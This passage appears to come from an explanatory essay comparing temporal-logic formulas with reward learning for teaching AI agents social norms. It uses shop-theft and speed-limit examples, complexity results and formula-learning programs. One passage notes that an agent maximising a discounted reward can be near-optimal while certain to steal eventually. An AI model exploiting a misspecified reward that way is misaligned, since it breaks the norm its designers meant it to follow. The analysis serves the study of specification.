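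The estimate therefore falls gradually as slips become more common, and an agent that maximises this reward still pays. The weaker preference matters only on a new errand where leaving early is worth more. A formula learner with a noise term also adjusts gradually. Exact fitting is fragile because it has to explain every example, and a reward learner that assumed perfect demonstrators would have the same weakness.

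### When most people break the rule

All these remedies assume that violations are fairly rare and independent. Suppose instead that 1 customer in 20 never pays and the rest always do, and that the 20 visits come from four customers who each made five. There is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the four is a thief, in which case at least a quarter of the recordings are thefts, well above a 10 per cent allowance.

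The problem is worse if most people break the norm. Suppose the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour. In 100 recorded trips, 30 drivers stay below 50, 65 reach a top speed between 50 and 60, and 5 go faster than 60. A learner that allows 5 per cent errors will conclude that the limit is 60. A Bayesian learner that expects 95 per cent compliance will reach the same conclusion. Each of the 65 trips between 50 and 60 is roughly 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as probable under a limit of 60, so together they favour that limit by a factor of about 10^83. The 30 slower trips favour a limit of 50 only slightly. If each were 1.2 times as probable under that limit, their combined factor would be about 240. Recording more trips like these would make the learner more certain of the wrong limit.

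Letting the learner estimate the rate of violations does not solve this. A limit of 50 with a 70 per cent violation rate explains the trips, but a limit of 45 with a higher violation rate may explain them too, and speed recordings give no reason to prefer the legal limit. The learner needs a different kind of evidence, such as a road sign, a fine or the way drivers brake when they see a police car. Reprimands helped the participants in Tan and Ong's study because they also show what people are supposed to do, even when most do something else.

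Reward learning has the same limitation. It would correctly infer that drivers like to travel at about 55, but not what the law requires. One could also argue that the drivers follow a real social norm of staying below 60, and that the learner has found it. The legal and social norms then conflict, and the designer of a self-driving car has to decide which one the car should learn.

### One wrong symbol

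A small error in a formula can completely change the behavior it requires. In this table, a customer, a thief and a browser all start on the mat. The customer pays and leaves, the thief leaves without ever paying, and the browser stays in the shop forever without paying.

| Formula | Change | Customer | Thief | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬exit) W paid | none | complies | violates | complies |
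| (¬exit) U paid | W becomes U | complies | violates | violates |
| (¬exit) ∨ paid | W becomes ∨ | complies | complies | complies |
| (¬exit) W ¬paid | extra ¬ | complies | complies | complies |
| exit W paid | missing ¬ | violates | violates | violates |
| (¬paid) W exit | propositions swapped | violates | complies | complies |

Replacing W with ∨ removes the norm, because ∨ applies only to the first step, when nobody is in the doorway. Swapping the propositions reverses the norm, so the customer violates the formula and the thief satisfies it.

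Small numerical errors in a reward have a limited effect. If every reward is off by at most ε, any policy's discounted total reward is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent that maximises the wrong reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2. Formulas have no comparable guarantee based on the number of wrong symbols. But even a small loss of reward can mean a broken norm. If a short cut through the staff-only storeroom is worth 0.50, the agent will stay out when the penalty is 0.51 but go in when it is 0.49.

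Learners also don't choose symbols at random. The last two formulas in the table fail whenever a customer pays and then leaves, so even noisy recordings would rule them out if most customers bought something. Learners are more likely to make errors that fit the recordings, such as choosing U instead of W when nobody browses without buying. Without any thefts to compare, the recordings also don't rule out the two formulas that permit everything. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish orders that reverse a true constraint from "extra" orders, which are stricter than necessary but don't lead the robot to do anything wrong. Treating extra orders as harmless is reasonable when a robot is laying a table, but in the shop, an agent that had learned U could wrongly accuse a customer who only browsed.

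### Can people catch the error?

Defenders of formulas reply that a person can read a wrong formula and correct it, for example by deleting "∨ raining" from (¬exit ∨ raining) W paid. This depends on the formula being short and the reader understanding it.

Two studies suggest that people often misread temporal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) catalogued common misunderstandings of LTL. One is reading U as W, which doesn't require its second part ever to come true. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of signal-temporal-logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. Their average accuracy was 45 per cent. Because they tended to approve what they read, they did worse on faulty specifications, which a reviewer most needs to catch, than on sound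 ones.

Neither study tested whether people could repair a norm learned by a program, or compared formulas with reward functions, which might be even harder to check. People may also do better if they judge a formula's consequences instead of its symbols. A shopkeeper who cannot explain W could still see from the table that a rule is wrong if it lets the thief go. The 2026 work on distinguishing queries uses this approach, with a teacher answering questions about example sequences.

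### Why short formulas are hard to find

Searching for a formula is hard even with perfect labels, and noise makes the search longer. Computer scientists usually study whether a formula of at most k symbols can separate a given set of acceptable finite sequences from a set of unacceptable ones. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2021) gave the first results, proving that this problem is NP-complete for three restricted versions of LTL. This means that a computer can check a proposed formula quickly, but a fast method that always solved the problem would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most experts believe that no such method exists.

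Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, extend this to every combination of "next", "eventually", "always", "and" and "or". Their formulas contain neither negation nor "until", so they exclude the shop norm. With a fixed vocabulary, the problem is NP-complete if the available operators include any of these pairs, and solvable in polynomial time otherwise:

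- "next" with "and";
- "next" with "or";
- "eventually" with "and";
- "always" with "or".

A useful language for norms will almost certainly contain one of these pairs. The problem is hard even with a small vocabulary, where each step can be only one of two or three kinds. Accepting a longer formula helps in some cases. For example, if the language has only "next" and "and", a fast algorithm can find a formula at most three times as long as the shortest.

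*Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) covers full LTL, including "until". In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) prove that if formulas can contain any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and" and "until", learning is NP-complete for LTL and for two logics that also describe what could happen. If that number is limited, the difficulty depends on the logic.

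These are worst-case results about finding a short formula. If any formula would do, Gaglione and colleagues' enormous one is quick to construct. A fixed limit on length also makes the problem manageable in principle. For the operators they study, Mascle and colleagues describe a simple search whose running time is roughly proportional to

(4m + 20)^k × n × ℓ,

where m is the number of kinds of step, k is the maximum formula size, n is the number of recordings and ℓ is their length. The shop has three kinds of step: *paid*, *exit* and neither. The first factor is then about a million for k = 4, a trillion for k = 8 and 4 × 10^22 for k = 15. Doubling the number of recordings only doubles the work, while each extra symbol multiplies it by 32.

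Standard inverse reinforcement learning avoids this search because it does not have to learn which parts of the past to track. A fairer comparison would be with a reward learner that also learns an automaton, which is a hard search too. Mascle and colleagues cite earlier proofs that finding the smallest automaton consistent with labelled examples is NP-hard, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee finding even a consistent automaton within a polynomial factor of the smallest size, unless all NP problems have fast solutions.

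### What current programs can do

Despite these results, programs have become much faster on typical problems. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bolt, a program that learns from labelled finite recordings. Bolt represents each formula as rows of ones and zeros that show where the formula is true. For a visit that goes mat, shelf, till, mat, doorway, the row for *exit* is 00001 and the row for *paid* is 00100. The row for X exit is 00010, the *exit* row shifted one place left. The row for (¬exit) W paid is 11100, and its leading 1 shows that the whole visit complies. Computers can perform such operations on many steps at once.

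Bolt first goes through all formulas of up to eight symbols, keeping only one from each group whose rows are identical on every recording. Going much further would take too much time and memory. If no formula separates the examples, Bolt uses "and" and "or" to combine the formulas it has found, keeping the 100 most promising combinations of each size. This suits specifications like the dinner table's, which consist of many short clauses joined by "and".

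The researchers assembled 15,595 artificial learning tasks, with recordings of 16 to 64 steps, and gave each program 60 seconds per task. Bolt solved 14,374 (92 per cent) on an ordinary processor, while Scarlet, the previous leading program of this kind, solved 74 per cent. Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70 per cent of the tasks, and its formulas were at least as short as Scarlet's in 98 per cent of cases. Bolt did worse on tasks where the unacceptable recordings differed from a single acceptable one in only a few entries, solving 304 of 500.

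Graphics processors, which carry out thousands of simple operations in parallel, can search even more formulas. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* describes a 2024 program that runs on them, by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, as "perhaps the most scalable one of all". In Bathie and colleagues' tests, it solved 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks it could handle (99 per cent), while Bolt solved 93 per cent of them. The graphics-processor program could not handle another 4,557 tasks because their recordings had 64 or more steps.

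A minute is far less than the nine hours Kasenberg and Scheutz's search took in CleaningWorld, but the problems differ. Their program had no examples of unacceptable behavior and had to work out how a random agent would behave in the environment. Bolt's task also assumes that every label is correct. If one label is wrong, joining formulas with "or" can easily create a false exception, such as "the customer pays before leaving, or it is raining". Greater speed therefore avoids many of the exact learner's timeouts but doesn't make the answers more trustworthy.

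### Learning to obey a known formula

An agent that has the right formula may still have to learn how to satisfy it in a new place. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when a trial-and-error algorithm is guaranteed, after a finite amount of practice, to have a high probability of finding a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible. They prove that this guarantee exists only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. The shop norm is not one of these, because a customer can browse for any length of time before stealing something.

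Their proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. In a shop version, a robot stands in a corridor with two buttons. Each press of the right button has a probability p of taking it to the till, and each press of the wrong one has the same probability of putting it out on the street with unpaid goods. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that keeps pressing the right button will always comply, while one that keeps pressing the wrong button will eventually steal. If p is 1 in 10,000, the robot has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any effect in 1,000 presses, and if it sees none, it has to guess which button is right. More practice would help for this value of p, but any fixed amount of practice is too little if p is small enough.

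Discounted rewards avoid the problem by giving little weight to the distant future. With a penalty of 10 for theft and a discount factor of 0.99, always pressing the wrong button incurs an expected discounted penalty of only about 0.1. An agent that does so can therefore be close to optimal under this reward, even though it is certain to steal eventually. Undiscounted rewards averaged over an infinite run also lack guarantees without further assumptions about the environment.

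The result applies when the agent knows nothing about how small the transition probabilities might be. If an engineer could guarantee that every possible effect has a probability of at least 1 in 100, a robot given that guarantee could almost certainly tell the buttons apart after 1,000 presses. The engineer could also limit the norm to the next 200 steps, which would make it learnable by Yang and colleagues' definition. Within that limit, with p at 1 in 10,000, the wrong button would lead to theft in about 2 per cent of visits.
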